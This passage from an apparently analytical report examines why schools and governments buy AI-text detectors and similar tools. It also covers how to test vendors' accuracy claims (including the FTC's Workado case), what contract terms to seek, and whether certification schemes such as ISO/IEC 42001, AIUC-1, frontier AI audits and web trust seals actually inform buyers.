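All this is plausible, but there is little direct evidence. Officials rarely tell a reporter that they bought something to protect themselves, and those in Broward County spoke about saving teachers' time. *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, by Hood, Jennings and colleagues, examined how officials responded to media criticism after school-leaving exams went wrong in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002, and estimated how each response affected the amount of blame the next day. The results didn't precisely match the paper's hypothesis, but they were consistent with the general idea that officials try to avoid blame.

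Fear of blame can also lead a buyer to cancel. Washington State dropped its detector after complaints from accused students made the tool a source of trouble. Because fear of blame can explain both buying and cancelling, it is hard to test as a motive unless we know beforehand which kind of blame the buyer fears more.

### Copying other institutions

In 1983, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field become more alike, partly because those unsure what to do copy others that seem successful. If universities buy detectors for this reason, they are also likely to cancel them in waves, because each cancellation makes the next one easier to defend.

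Some of the evidence fits the idea that universities influence one another's decisions. When Washington State cancelled its detector, its vice provost named six other universities that did without one. Several South African universities gave up theirs within a year, and Southampton decided to leave Turnitin a few months before UCL did. But these universities may have been responding to the same circumstances. Southampton and UCL faced the same proposed licence, and the South African universities could read the same research. The dates alone can't show whether one university influenced another.

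Copying another institution's decision can be sensible. If one university tests a detector well and a hundred others follow its decision, they all benefit from the test. But if the first university never tested it, the hundred that follow make the product look well established without adding any information about whether it works. Whether copying helps therefore depends on whether institutions share their test results as well as their decisions.

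Buyers often don't keep buying. The US Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it didn't improve on existing methods enough to justify the cost. GAO found that staff recorded no lessons from this purchase, although the department has several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO examined collected such lessons systematically, because their policies didn't require it. Piggybacking, in which a city adopts another government's contract, has a similar weakness, because the city often doesn't renegotiate the contract to add its own requirements.

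### Checking for the sake of having checked

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in 1997 that checking can become a ritual that organisations value for showing they have checked, whatever they find. The way public bodies vet AI products provides some support for this.

Hundreds of American public bodies use the AI FactSheet, a standard form on which sellers answer 23 questions about their product. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who sell to or work for public bodies. They found no performance results in 21 of the forms, 18 of which mentioned a measure of performance without giving a number. Other sellers gave a figure but said little about the test behind it, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported tests used public data. The coalition of governments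 behind the form mainly checks that sellers have completed it, so a seller can meet the requirement without giving any evidence that the product works.

A check that can't change the decision is a better example of ritual. In some of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, the employees who reviewed AI products had no power to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the seller hadn't met the city's standards. In another city, a seller refused to give basic performance information because it was "proprietary". Under city policy, that answer wasn't acceptable and the IT director could refuse the purchase, so she turned the product down.

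The forms have some practical value. Sellers and officials told Kuehnert and colleagues that they used the forms to start a conversation, and a vague answer can prompt a good follow-up question. Sellers had reasons for leaving information out, such as the risk that competitors would obtain the forms through public-records requests. Some had built their products on another company's model and didn't know what data had gone into it.

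At Washington State, instructors gave detector scores too much weight and reported students on that evidence alone. If teachers ran essays through a detector just to have done it, the scores would make little difference, so ritual is a poor explanation for what happens after the purchase.

### When a weak signal is worth paying for

Most American teachers say that students' use of AI has given them extra work deciding whether an essay is a student's own. A tool that narrows the search can help them, even if it is often wrong. Institutions may therefore have a practical reason to buy one, besides the mistakes and self-protection already discussed.

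If a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, a flag makes the odds that AI wrote the essay 90 times higher. In a class where AI wrote one essay in a hundred, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 90:99, which is just under even. That is enough reason to talk to the student, but not to punish them.

Suppose the teacher then finds in the document's history that the whole essay appeared in one paste. If such a paste is ten times as common among students who used AI as among those who didn't, the odds that the student used AI rise to about 9 to 1, a probability of about 90%. The calculation works only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, and the results of two detectors often aren't.

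Buying a detector for this purpose is reasonable if staff have time to look further, other evidence exists, and a student can clear their name before anything happens to their grade. John Grady's routine in Shaker Heights roughly meets these conditions. Weapons scanners usually do too, because a guard can settle the matter in a minute by searching the bag.

Schools can treat a detector's score as the verdict when one of these conditions fails. Ailsa Ostovitz's teacher lowered her grade before discussing the score with her family, and Adelphi's system treated Orion Newby as responsible by default. Time pressure makes this more likely, since investigating further takes the time that schools hoped the detector would save.

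### Who pays for a wrong flag

A school might skip the inquiry even if it understands the error rates, which can be illustrated with a simple model using invented dollar amounts. Take the same school, with 1,800 correct flags and 80 wrong ones. Suppose the detector costs $2,000 and each correct flag is worth $20 to the school. If the school treats the score as proof, each wrong flag does $1,000 of harm through a lost grade, a hearing and the accused student's distress. If the score only starts an inquiry, each wrong flag does $100 of harm, but staff spend ten minutes, costing $5, on each of the 1,880 flags. In both cases the school bears 10% of the harm from wrong flags, and students bear the rest.

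| | Score counts as proof | Score starts an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Value of correct flags | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| Price of the detector | −$2,000 | −$2,000 |
| Staff time for inquiries | $0 | −$9,400 |
| School's share of harm | −$8,000 | −$800 |
| **Result for the school** | **$26,000** | **$23,800** |
| Students' share of harm | −$72,000 | −$7,200 |
| **Result for both together** | **−$46,000** | **$16,600** |

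If the school considers only its own costs, it will treat the detector's score as proof, because that leaves it $2,200 better off than holding inquiries, but students lose an extra $64,800. When the effects on students are counted too, the detector is worth buying if the school investigates each flag, but harmful if it doesn't.

More generally, let *v* be the value of a correct flag, *P* the price of the detector, *h* the harm from a wrong flag and *s* the share of that harm the school bears. When the score counts as proof, the school gains from buying if

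1,800*v* − *P* > 80*sh*

With the figures above, this holds if *s* is below 42.5%. If the school bore half the harm, it would lose $6,000 by treating scores as proof, and would do better to hold inquiries or do without the detector.

The model may also explain why schools test so little. Suppose a better detector would produce 8 wrong flags instead of 80. If scores count as proof, the improvement is worth $72,000 to the school and its students together, but only $7,200 to the school alone. The school therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $7,200 on finding and buying the better detector.

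The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If each inquiry took half an hour instead of ten minutes, staff time would cost $28,200, and the school and its students together would lose $2,200. If AI wrote only 1% of the essays, the 90 correct flags would be worth $1,800, which is less than the price of the detector, so the school would lose by buying it even if it ignored the harm to students. The model also leaves out deterrence, which would favour buying, and the time honest students spend protecting themselves. If students ran one in ten of the 8,000 human-written essays through detectors, as Ostovitz now does with her homework, it would take 400 hours at half an hour per essay.

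Complaints, failed hearings and lawsuits shift some of the harm from students to the institution, which may help explain why Washington State cancelled. Schools that use scanners already pay for many of the false alarms, because their own staff search the bags.

### Telling the explanations apart

The role of existing contracts is the easiest to establish, because invoices, licence terms and interviews show how an institution acquired a tool, so nobody has to guess at motives. There is also strong support for the explanation that a tool's quality is hidden from buyers. It follows from how the tools work, and the ADE 651 shows that users can trust a device that doesn't work at all. Surveys and interviews clearly show that staff want help, but that doesn't explain why buyers accept sellers' figures.

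The evidence doesn't show whether districts buy these tools because they fear blame, copy their neighbours or want to be seen checking. A district with any of these motives might buy a well-known product, announce the purchase and never test it. The cost model adds another possibility, that a district fully understands the errors but leaves students to bear most of the harm.

An experiment could at least separate ignorance from these other motives. Researchers would test the tools that many schools use, send a random half of the schools the results for their own tool, and see which schools cancelled or changed their settings. If schools keep poor tools because they don't know the tools are poor, those that receive bad results should act on them. If schools mainly want protection or a procedure, many would change nothing, and some might prefer not to receive the results.

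The FTC's settlement with Evolv came fairly close to such an experiment, but the notice of customers' right to cancel included no detection rates to help them decide.

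## Can a vendor's claim be checked before money is spent?

A buyer can check most claims about a text detector before paying, using its own essays and some staff time. American law requires sellers to have evidence for the performance they advertise, but a regulator may not ask for it until long after the first sale. The FTC, the regulator in the Evolv case, treats a performance claim as deceptive if the seller lacked adequate evidence when making it, so it doesn't have to prove that the product performs badly. In 2025 it used this rule against the seller of an AI-text detector.

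### A detector advertised as 98% accurate

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold its detector mainly to marketers, students and other writers, at $49 a month for unlimited use. In advertisements that ran until June 2024, it claimed 98% accuracy and said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. Its website presented false positives as a strength, saying the detector would flag human writing that "sounds robotic". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the model behind the detector nor tested it on the kinds of text its customers submitted.

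The model was free to download. Two Norwegian undergraduates, Nicolai Sivesind and Andreas Winje, had made it for a thesis on machine-written academic prose. They trained it on 20,000 research abstracts, half by people and half by ChatGPT, and published their test results. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, the project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives its accuracy on new abstracts as 98.2%. It caught 99.7% of the AI abstracts, and 96.8% of its flags were right. If the test set was half human, it wrongly flagged about 3.3% of the human abstracts, so nearly all its errors, even on the kind of text it was built for, were human abstracts flagged as AI. The same page offered a version trained partly on Wikipedia text, which would have matched Workado's advertising better.

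On non-academic text, the students' best result was 74.5% accuracy, and the model caught only 53.2% of AI-written passages. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave 53% as the accuracy rate, and an official called the product "no better than a coin toss". That is too harsh, because a coin toss would also flag half of all human writing. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human ones. Its main fault was missing almost half the AI text. The FTC also called the testing independent, which is true in that the students had no connection with Workado, but they were testing their own model.

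The FTC issued the final order on August 21, 2025, after a 3–0 vote. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid nothing, but each future violation could cost it up to $53,088. It also had to email its subscribers that, according to the FTC, it had no proof of its 98% claim. The email doesn't include the students' lower figures.

### What counts as evidence

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars Workado from making any claim about how well a detector works without "competent and reliable evidence". The evidence must come from tests or other research that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. It must also be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness each time Workado makes or repeats the claim. Workado might therefore have to stop advertising an accuracy figure measured on last year's chatbots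 once its customers are checking text from newer ones.

The order lists the records that Workado must keep about its tests, and a buyer could ask any seller for the same things:

- the data used for testing, and where they came from
- the reasons for thinking those data suit the product's expected uses
- the steps taken to keep training texts out of the test
- the numbers of right and wrong results for human and AI text separately

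Workado could not have answered the second item well, because its figure came from research abstracts, while its customers were checking marketing copy.

The definition sets no minimum sample size or maximum error rate. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing and will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

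Orders like this one do little for people who have already paid. The FTC finished the case 14 months after the advertisements stopped and a year after Workado withdrew the paid subscription. The order lasts 20 years but binds only Workado, so a competitor with an equally weak claim can keep making it until the FTC investigates. The order also sets no performance standard, so Workado may sell a detector that misses half of all AI text as long as it doesn't mislead customers about this. If Workado makes no performance claims, it needs no evidence.

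An earlier plan would have helped buyers more. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a requirement that Workado post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order omits this requirement, although one of its definitions still refers to it. EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, praised the FTC for bringing the case, and both EPIC and the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked it to make Workado submit the detector for independent testing. The FTC refused, replying that the existing terms were adequate.

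### An acceptance test for a university

A university that wants to test a text detector before buying it already has most of the material it needs in its archive of essays written before ChatGPT.

The university should first write down what counts as a pass. It might require that the detector wrongly flag at most 0.5% of human essays, the university's policy cap, and catch at least 85% of AI-written ones. It also has to fix the cut-off score, the minimum essay length and whether a "mixed" verdict counts as a flag. If staff choose the cut-off after seeing the results, they will fit it to those particular essays and make the detector look better than it is.

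Next, the university needs at least 600 essays that it knows people wrote, each by a different student. If the detector flags none of them, its false positive rate is probably below 0.5%, by the rule of three. The university also needs a separate sample of similar size from non-native writers. If it split 600 essays evenly between native and non-native writers and the detector flagged none, it could conclude only that the rate for each group is probably below 1%. Even with 600 essays from each group, only a large difference between their false positive rates would be obvious. At true rates of 0.2% and 2%, the university would expect about one wrong flag in one group and 12 in the other. At 0.5% and 1%, it would expect three and six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

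Old essays can make the test too easy if the seller already has them. A university that has used Turnitin's plagiarism checker for years has sent the company much of its archive, and Turnitin may have used those essays to develop its detector. The university could avoid this problem by testing with typed-up exam scripts, or with coursework from departments that used another system. Some recent essays written under supervision would show whether the detector works on the way students write now.

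Staff can produce the AI-written essays by giving the university's own assignment questions to the chatbots that students currently use. With 100 essays from each of three models, a measured miss rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points overall and six for each model. Some prompts should ask the chatbot to imitate a student's style, because imitation made all three detectors in Epoch AI's test miss more AI-written text. Staff can also run a separate batch of human essays that a chatbot has polished, to see how the detector treats help that the university allows.

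A rule that allows no wrong flags can reject a good detector. A detector with a true false positive rate of 0.1%, well within the cap, still has a 45% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 600 essays. With a larger sample, the university can allow a few errors without making it easier for poor detectors to pass.

| Human essays tested | Wrong flags allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
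|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 5% | 55% |
| 950 | 1 | 5% | 75% |
| 1,260 | 2 | 5% | 87% |
| 1,550 | 3 | 5% | 93% |

A university with a large digital archive should use the largest of these samples, because adding more human essays takes little work once staff have set up the test.

A pass applies only to the version the university tested. After each update, staff should run the human essays again and add essays from any chatbot that has become popular since the last test.

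### What 100 essays can't reveal

If a university tests a detector on 100 human-written essays and finds no wrong flags, the true rate of wrong flags could still be as high as about 3%. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human essays would get through such a trial without an error 37% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 2% would do so 13% of the time. A clean trial is therefore compatible with a rate of either 0.1% or 2%, which would mean 20 or 400 wrong flags a year at a university that checks 20,000 human-written essays. If half the essays in the trial are by non-native writers, the rate for that group could be as high as about 6%, because the trial included only 50 of their essays.

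One wrong flag in 100 isn't very informative either, because the true rate could be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 5%.

A small trial is still good at exposing a very bad product. At 98% accuracy, Workado's detector should have missed about two of 100 AI-written marketing texts, but by the students' figures it would have missed about 47. A buyer could start with 100 texts of each kind and run the full test only if the detector does well.

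### Terms to put in the contract

A university can't run an acceptance test before signing a contract if the seller refuses access until then, as happened to some of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied. It can still sign a contract that requires payment only after the product passes. The university would have to ask for this term, because contracts often start from standard templates written by the seller's or buyer's lawyers. Johnson and colleagues found that cities' contracts committed them to payments but gave sellers little obligation to remedy any harm their algorithms caused.

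| Contract term | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| The seller discloses its test data and error rates | The university can see whether the test used student essays |
| The university may publish its own results | Other buyers can use them |
| The seller gives notice before each update | Staff have time to repeat the test |
| The university may keep or return to an earlier version | A failed update doesn't interrupt the service |
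| The university may leave, with a refund, if the product fails | The seller bears part of the cost of a poor product |
| The seller may not keep or train on the test essays | The next test remains a fair one |

Some software licences forbid customers to publish performance tests. Database companies have used these terms, known as DeWitt clauses, since the 1980s. They are named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose published benchmark showed Oracle's software performing poorly. A university should check a detector's licence for a similar ban and have it removed before signing. Sellers can reasonably worry that a badly run test will damage their reputation, so the contract could give them two weeks to comment on the results before publication, but no right to block it.

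### What public buyers have to do

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), issued in 2025 by OMB, the White House budget office, requires US federal agencies to test AI products before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable". When agencies run an independent evaluation, they must use data they have defined themselves. The data should resemble what the product will handle in use, and the seller should have no access to them. These rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to renewals of older contracts.

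The memo includes versions of several contract terms in the table. Sellers must give agencies the access and time they need for testing. OMB encourages agencies to require sellers to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one falls short. It also asks agencies to consider requiring notice of new AI features. Contracts must not stop an agency from disclosing test results internally, but the memo doesn't secure a right to publish them.

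M-25-22 also exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, if they are widely available and have substantial uses that don't involve AI. A plagiarism checker with an added AI detector might well qualify, so a similar rule for universities could fail to cover the way many of them got Turnitin's detector.

It is too early to judge whether agencies comply with the memo, because the contracts that GAO examined for its April 2026 report predate it. Officials at all five agencies in the report had trouble deciding how to test AI products, and staff at the government's standards institute, NIST, told the auditors that well-defined universal tests don't exist yet. In its summary of the memo, GAO writes that agencies are "encouraged" to test products before purchase, which suggests that the word "practicable" leaves them a lot of freedom.

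Some federal buyers already test AI products before committing to them. Managers of Maven, a military programme that uses AI to find possible targets in images, gave small contracts to several companies and tried their products before making larger purchases. They had learned from early contracts that they couldn't hold sellers to unwritten requirements. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, ran chatbots through a set of reliability tests before awarding multi-year contracts.

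The GSA has also been drafting a standard contract clause for AI. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* reports that the March 2026 draft would have let the government test a seller's system at any time against the government's own undisclosed benchmarks, including for "unsolicited ideological content". The law firm objected that the draft gave no standard for what counts as ideological. A buyer can avoid that objection by publishing the pass mark and keeping the test material secret. The June revision added protections for sellers. They would get written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government could end a contract for cause, and they could leave trade secrets out of their documentation, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The clause now focuses on protecting government data in language models and was still a proposal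 in July, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

Public bodies outside the federal government can follow IEEE 3119, a voluntary standard from an international engineering association. IEEE's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* calls it the first standard for buying AI. It divides a purchase into six processes, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract, and one of them is evaluating the product. The standard came out in May 2025, is 177 pages long and costs about €167, according to its catalogue entry (IEEE, 2025). Buyers who follow it still have to decide what error rate to accept, and it is too new to have much of a record.

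M-25-22 doesn't bind school districts or universities, though they can copy its terms. Few American teachers have formal guidance from administrators on using AI tools, let alone on testing them.

### Small buyers and shared tests

A small college or school district may be unable to afford a full acceptance test. Suppose the test costs $10,000, mostly in staff time. That would be less than 2% of what Broward County is paying Turnitin over three years, so a district of that size has little excuse for skipping it. For Shaker Heights, the test would cost nearly twice as much as a year's GPTZero licences.

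Twenty districts like Shaker Heights could share one $10,000 test for $500 each. Sharing would be easiest for buyers that already purchase together. Cal State's chancellor's office could have paid for the test with a tenth of what it spent on extending Turnitin's detector to more campuses.

The GovAI Coalition, the group of governments behind the AI FactSheet, shows that public bodies can share product information on a large scale. It has more than 600 member organisations and a searchable public registry, but the registry holds forms that sellers filled in about their own products. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that the coalition also help governments exchange their experiences as customers. Test results would be the most useful thing to exchange. OMB has ordered a shared collection of advice and contract terms for federal agencies, but only the executive branch can use it, which excludes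 buyers such as school districts.

Colleges can share a test of a detector, but the pooled result may not hold for each of them. If ten colleges each contribute 60 human-written essays and the detector flags none of the 600, its average false-positive rate across the group is probably below 0.5%. From its own 60 essays, a single college can conclude only that its rate is probably below about 5%. A nursing college whose students write formulaic case reports could therefore have a much higher rate than the rest, and should also test the detector on its own reports. Each college has a reason to wait for another to pay for the shared test. A university system or regional purchasing group can solve that by charging all its members, and it can publish the results while keeping the essays from sellers.

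## Would independent certification solve the problem?

Independent certification would help buyers if certifiers measured error rates and turned down products that did badly. Most schemes proposed by governments and companies certify something else, usually a company's procedures or an assessor's skills. Web seals and hiring audits also show that a certificate can be worth little, or even be a bad sign, when the checks behind it are weak.

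### What a certifier can check

A certifier can examine a product's measured performance, such as the share of human essays that a text detector wrongly flags. It can also examine the seller's procedures or the competence of the testers. A buyer who wants to know how often a detector is wrong needs a certificate of performance. Certifying the procedures or the testers helps only indirectly, by making it more likely that someone competent measured the error rate.

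ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. It specifies no maximum error rate. Suppose two companies sell text detectors, and both test every release, record the result and have a manager approve it. Both could be certified even if one company's detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human essays and the other's wrongly flags 5%.

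The certificate still has some value because a certified company should have test records that a buyer can ask to see. An auditor applying this standard would probably have asked Workado why it had never tested its detector on the marketing copy its customers were checking.

Someone also has to check the certifiers, and in Britain UKAS, the national accreditation service, does this. In 2025 it was running a pilot to accredit the companies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and twelve more companies were applying in a second round. Under this arrangement, UKAS examines the certifier, the certifier examines the seller's procedures, and only the seller tests the detector by running essays through it.

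### The British roadmap

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance. It could certify individual professionals, certify processes such as bias audits, or accredit assurance firms. It chose to begin with professionals because it judged the market too immature for the other two. The roadmap did not cover certification of AI products.

The roadmap gives good reasons for caution about certifying processes. Experts still disagree about the best way to check an AI system, so a certificate could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. Certification is also slow. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, it took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. Text detectors can change in less than a semester, so a product certificate issued at that pace would often describe a version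 the seller had already replaced.

The government asked a consortium to spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills assessors need, and a map of the information they require from the companies they assess. A certification or registration scheme would come later. By June 2026 the consortium had divided the work, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads on qualifications, while the National Physical Laboratory and the government's AI Security Institute work on measurement. A separate £11 million fund is meant to pay for new assurance methods.

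Better-qualified assessors would help, since British firms told the government they struggle to find people with the right mix of skills. But after Evolv's stadium test, buyers saw only an edited version of the testers' report, which more competent testers wouldn't have prevented.

### Insurance tied to an audit

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, links certification to insurance. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). Testers try to make the agent invent facts, leak data or act dangerously, and companies whose agents do well could get cheaper insurance. Fortune (2025) reported that Kvist, the company's co-founder, compared this to the discount drivers get for airbags.

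AIUC-1 is closer to a certificate of performance than ISO/IEC 42001 is, because it includes tests of the agent itself. The British standards body BSI already offers the certification, which BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes as a mix of adversarial testing and structured audit. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to get an insurance policy based on the certification.

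That certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, but this number means little without knowing how many succeeded. If an agent withstood all 5,000, its failure rate against similar attacks would probably be below 0.06%, by the rule of three. If 250 succeeded, the rate would be about 5%. A buyer should ask how many attacks succeeded and how many can succeed before an agent is denied certification.

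The security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, although accredited auditors collect the evidence and write the reports. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes harm.

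Their reply is convincing for harms that lead to claims, such as a leak of customers' data, but much weaker for harms that stay hidden. A student who accepts a lower grade after a text detector wrongly flags their work doesn't file a claim, so an insurer that covered these detectors could profit even if the certified ones wrongly flagged many students' work. An insurer's losses also stop at the policy limit, however great the harm. The first policies are too recent for their claims to show whether certified agents are safer than uncertified ones.

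### Licensed verifiers in the United States

Several American states are considering or have adopted versions of a plan for *independent verification organisations*, whose main backer is Fathom. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets outcome-based safety standards and licensed private bodies compete to check whether AI systems meet them. AI companies volunteer for the checks in return for a trusted mark and more legal certainty.

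| Where | What the measure does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Sets criteria for verification organisations and creates a register of AI auditors | Law since September 2026; register due by January 1, 2029 |
| Illinois | Requires yearly outside audits of major developers of advanced AI | Signed in July 2026 |
| Virginia | Orders a study of a possible framework | Signed in April 2026 |
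| Connecticut | Sets up a voluntary pilot programme | Passed the legislature in 2026 |
| US Congress | Would have licensed organisations oversee the most advanced models | Discussion draft from June 2026 |

Fathom (2026) announced that Virginia had become the first state to "advance" the framework, but the state's law only requires a legislative commission to evaluate one. Illinois goes furthest, with audits that StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes as mandatory.

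California's two laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). If no state law limits how often a text detector may be wrong, the auditor has no legal limit to check its error rate against. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out covered audits. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California would create its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing.

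An earlier version of one of the bills would have given buyers more information than a single pass mark, which can't distinguish a product that barely passed from an excellent one. According to a California State Assembly analysis, that version included separate standards for systems that merely obey the law and for those that substantially exceed its requirements.

Competition among verifiers could lower prices and encourage better methods. But a company that can choose its verifier has a reason to choose a lenient one, so the plan depends on the state withdrawing licences from verifiers who approve too many systems. As Fathom describes the federal draft, a verifier would also notify the US Attorney General when a system stopped complying, and the government could then take the AI company to court.

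### Graded audits of AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits for the companies that build the most capable models. Each audit would state one of four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much the auditor had checked rather than taken on trust.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
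| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with its safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Yes |
| 2, moderate | At least several months | Key systems in more depth, safety documents, and staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models, and any area of concern | No |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Enough of the company's systems, hardware and management to detect deliberate deception | No |

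Audits at the two lower levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all such companies and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, a non-profit evaluator, among the first level 1 audits. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had far less access and could use a model only as an ordinary customer would.

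The proposal also addresses how any certificate can mislead people about risk even when the auditor is right about the thing examined. A company might submit its best-behaved model while running a riskier one internally, or relax a filter after the audit. Two components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the model itself easy to steal. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, and want findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change.

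Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that carry out or sell such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC. They know the practical obstacles well, but they would also benefit if audits became standard.

### The auditors in the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that companies should set up controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. An internal team checks these controls, and an independent outside auditor assesses whether they work. The team and the auditor both report to an independent board committee.

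The companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They have until January 31, 2027, to put in place minimum internal standards for the controls. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist. They could then criticise a draft, but at first they would have no fixed standards to audit against.

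The accord creates no legal duty. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish, and none of the dated commitments is to publish their findings. A company could keep every promise by hiring an auditor whose conclusions only its board reads. That might improve safety inside the company, but it would give buyers no evidence about the model.

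### Web seals that attracted the wrong sites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a non-profit that certified their privacy practices. The economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, using a list of more than 500,000 popular sites and safety ratings from a company called SiteAdvisor. His paper, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, reported that 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

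In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman found that sites with seals were still riskier than sites without them when he allowed for a site's popularity and basic type, and when he looked only at complex commercial sites. So the difference doesn't seem to arise only because commercial sites are both riskier and more likely to want a seal. Edelman blames lax checking. A dishonest site gains more from a seal than a well-known honest one does, because visitors already trust the honest site. If the certifier rejects few applicants, the seal goes mostly to the sites that gain most from it, which economists call adverse selection.

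The same thing could happen with AI products. Suppose 800 sellers have good products and 200 have poor ones. The sellers with poor products are keener to get a certificate, so 60% of them apply, compared with 20% of the others. The certifier passes 95% of the good products submitted. How reliable the certificate is then depends on how many of the poor products it also passes.

| Poor applicants that pass | Good sellers certified | Poor sellers certified | Share of certified sellers that are poor | Share of the rest that are poor |
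|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 152 | 96 | 39% | 14% |
| 10% | 152 | 12 | 7% | 22% |

With the lax check, a buyer would do better to avoid certified products. In general, if *a* is the share of sellers that apply and *p* the share of applicants that pass, then

odds that a certified seller is poor = odds for all sellers × (*a*ₚₒₒᵣ / *a*_good) × (*p*ₚₒₒᵣ / *p*_good)

A certificate is evidence that a seller is good only if good sellers are more likely than poor ones to have one. If poor sellers apply three times as often as good ones, their applications must pass less than a third as often. A certifier can also change who applies. If customers or the law required every seller to get a certificate, good and poor sellers would apply at the same rate, and even a fairly weak check would give buyers some information.

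TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study and called its process rigorous, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sets of figures could be right, since a certifier can reject 12% of applicants and still approve too many bad sites. A stronger defense is that TRUSTe's standards covered privacy, whereas SiteAdvisor looked at dangers such as spam and harmful downloads. A site could follow its privacy policy and still be unsafe. But visitors who saw the word "trust" on a seal had little reason to draw that distinction, and a school might similarly mistake an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for proof that a detector works.

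Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. His study doesn't count against all certification, because the seal from BBBOnline, a rival with somewhat stricter requirements, seemed to be a mildly good sign.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City made a form of certification compulsory in 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. They must also publish the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The auditor compares outcomes across groups using the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths rule. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing it. A published ratio is more useful than a seal in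 one way, because readers can see how bad the result is.

In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues looked up 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 of them. Outsiders can't tell whether the other 373 broke the law, since some may not use automated tools, or may use them in ways the law doesn't cover. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so an employer whose audit results look bad has a reason to decide that it doesn't.

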